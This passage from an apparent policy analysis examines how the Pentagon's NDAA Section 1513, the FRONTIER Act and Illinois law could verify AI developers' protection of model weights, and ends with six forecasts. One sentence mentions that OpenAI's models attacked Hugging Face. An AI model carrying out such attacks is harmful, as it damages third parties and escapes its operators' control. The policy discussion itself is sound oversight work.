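Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules for the companies that supply it with AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, and the law expressly includes model weights.

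The Pentagon must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's standards and extend its existing programs, including CMMC. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified work. That is much stricter than the 110 requirements, and stricter than anything in the state AI laws.

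The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under its contracts follow the framework. This could close the gap in the False Claims Act. If protecting the weights became a contract term, a developer that knowingly violated it and still billed the government could face a fraud suit, and an employee who exposed the violation could claim a share of the recovery.

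The section leaves open who would check compliance, and CMMC has relied mainly on self-assessment since July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress also set no date for finishing the framework. Congress asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026. That deadline had passed when the Washington Examiner published *Binders won't stop bullets*, and no finished framework or purchasing rule appears to have followed by early December.

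Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of stricter security against how much it would slow AI development. That is reasonable, since delaying useful military software could also do harm. But the Pentagon suspended CMMC for similar reasons, and under this text it could keep the AI requirements light.

Crowell & Moring expect the framework to influence the whole market, and it could, because developers often sell the Pentagon the same model they sell to other customers. But a developer might instead keep a copy for the Pentagon on a separate, well-guarded network. CMMC encourages contractors to isolate sensitive drawings this way, which works for drawings. Isolation would do little to protect model weights if an identical copy remained on the developer's commercial servers, because a thief could steal the less protected copy.

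### The dispute over mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest published case for outside audits. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its protection against theft, with access to staff and confidential records. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have deeper access and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the techniques for the third and fourth levels do not yet exist.

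Some of the evidence that audits help comes from tests by the British and US governments, which found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. Those tests mostly concerned how models behave. The Pentagon's audits are better evidence about security, since several contractors fixed basic weaknesses during or soon after an inspection.

Brundage founded a nonprofit that advocates such audits, and some of his co-authors work for organizations that might perform them. OpenAI, his former employer, also supports a version of the idea. It backed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it could support mandatory outside evaluation under a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas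 obligatorias para la IA* (2026).

The bill would require two kinds of outside check, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

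A less prominent part of the bill may matter most for model weights. It would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which must cover the security of weights. This could create the first US legal minimum for weight security and let auditors check companies against something firmer than their own promises.

The main objection to requiring audits is that nobody is ready for them. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois lawmakers that the audit requirement created "an impossible compliance obligation". It argued that developers would face penalties from January 2028 even though frontier models had no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods.

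The defense record supports part of this objection. CMMC also ran short of assessors, though AI developers would need far fewer. The objection is stronger on the lack of standards, because two competent auditors could examine the same network and disagree about whether it would stop a state attacker. That is a reason to write a standard before the audits begin, but waiting for a perfect one would leave developers to assess their own security for years.

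NetChoice also worries about trade secrets. Its policy director said the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the House bill could put them at risk, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because an auditor's notes would be worth stealing. Illinois lets developers impose security protocols on auditors when giving them unredacted material, according to Wilson Sonsini. CMMC offers a further precaution, which is to leave the evidence with the contractor.

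Other critics accept outside checks but doubt that they would be independent or well staffed. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal workers to enforce it, the earlier draft was "just words on paper". *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, says that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay the evaluators. C3PAOs have the same problem, since contractors choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require independence and have GAO report on it every year, but auditors would still want to be hired again.

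Supporters of private verification, including the Foundation for American Innovation in its case for the FRONTIER Act, argue that private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than the government. The Pentagon gave much the same reason for using C3PAOs. For AI, the expertise argument is sound, but the capacity argument is weaker because there are so few companies to inspect. Government assessors could examine the network security of a few developers while private specialists tested the models.

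Audits could also spread without a law if insurers and large business customers demanded them, as Brundage suggested they might in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Such demand might address failures that cost them money. But they have less reason to pay for protection against a spy agency that would never touch their data, and the developers with the weakest security would be the least likely to volunteer for audits.

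### Six predictions

The percentages below are judgments based on the defense record and on how AI developers differ from contractors.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders first test specific security claims, most developers will fall short of at least one important claim | 80% | Published tests of at least four developers in which half or more meet every important claim |
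| At least one developer will drop or loosen a testable security promise during 2027, before the Illinois audits begin | 75% | Frameworks at the end of 2027 that keep every testable promise made by the start of that year |
| Through 2029, US regulators will accept plans in place of finished defenses against top state attackers | 85% | A rule in force by then that bars a developer from selling or using a model if its defenses are late |
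| Insiders will expose most of the false security statements by developers that become public by 2030 | 60% | Outside tests, thefts or official inquiries expose at least half |
| No US rule will require regular simulated attacks on the systems that hold weights before 2030 | 70% | Such a rule in force by the end of 2029 |
| Companies or officials will try to delay, suspend or narrow the first mandatory audits because of cost, speed or a lack of auditors | 90% | Illinois audits begin in 2028 without any formal attempt to do so |

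The defense record most directly supports the prediction that AI developers will inflate their self-reports. Government assessors scored 16 contractors an average of 114 points lower than the contractors had scored themselves. Many of the failures auditors found were gaps in coverage, such as a firm not enabling multifactor authentication on every computer. An AI developer could similarly fail to protect a forgotten copy of its model weights on a researcher's laptop or a partner's server.

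The best reason to doubt this prediction is that developers can afford excellent security staff. In the industry's 2019 survey, large contractors reported better security than small ones. Anthropic has also published some of its own shortfalls. But the government alleged serious gaps at Raytheon and Honeywell, which were also large. Developers may avoid failing a test mainly because they make few claims specific enough to test.

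Developers may loosen their promises before audits begin. In 2022 the prospect of inspection led 156 contractors to cut their scores sharply, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard the same month it began applying it. The Illinois audits give developers another reason to promise less.

Publicity discourages developers from loosening their promises, because they must justify material changes in public and rivals may advertise stricter promises. A looser promise can also be more honest, as many contractors' lower scores probably were. The prediction is fairly likely to come true because it requires only one developer to loosen its promises.

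In 2017, the Pentagon accepted contractors' plans to add security controls in place of the controls themselves, and Anthropic's security roadmap already consists of goals with dates that the company can change. CMMC's 180-day limit for closing remaining gaps is evidence that a government can become stricter. However, that limit took almost eight years to reach contracts, and it applied to safeguards that companies could buy. No AI developer can yet buy reliable protection against the top-priority operations of the best state hackers. A regulator that refused every plan would have to stop the whole industry, so regulators will probably accept plans, some of which will be justified.

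Whistleblowers started most of the known cybersecurity fraud cases. Insiders at AI developers have less incentive to report failures, since most of the laws that apply pay no reward and many employees own shares that would lose value if they exposed a failure. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 allege that it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up, though the dispute does not concern the security of model weights.

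Outsiders may also find more at AI companies than they did at contractors. Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's models, and hired specialists broke into Anthropic's Slack workspace. Evidence about AI companies is therefore less certain to come from insiders. But outsiders mostly reveal incidents, and showing that a company's statement was false usually requires someone who knows what its managers had read.

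Verification of AI developers' security is likely to be slow to arrive, as it was in defense. Thirteen years after the Pentagon began requiring security from contractors, it still had no general requirement for outside certification. CMMC took about six years from the law that ordered it to its first general use in contracts. At that pace, the requirements under section 1513 would reach contracts at the end of 2031.

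AI legislation could move much faster. Illinois set a date for its audits when it passed its law, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Some developers already hire specialists to attack their systems, so a law could require them to do this regularly and summarize the results. But the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both rely mainly on audits of frameworks and company practices, and neither expressly requires an attempt to reach the model weights.

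Pressure to suspend the checks is the safest prediction because that pressure has already begun. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's main phase partly because there were too few assessors, and NetChoice has made a similar argument against the Illinois audits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defense that explicitly rejected a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

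Cost is a weak argument for AI developers to make against outside audits. Even a $5 million audit would take only 1 percent of annual revenue from a developer at the $500 million Illinois threshold, and 0.025 percent from one with $20 billion. No small suppliers would leave the market, and some of the largest developers have endorsed outside checks. Opponents will probably talk more about speed, secrecy and competition with China. They have a roughly even chance of succeeding, because developers' hardships draw less sympathy than those of machine shops, but developers have much better access to the White House.
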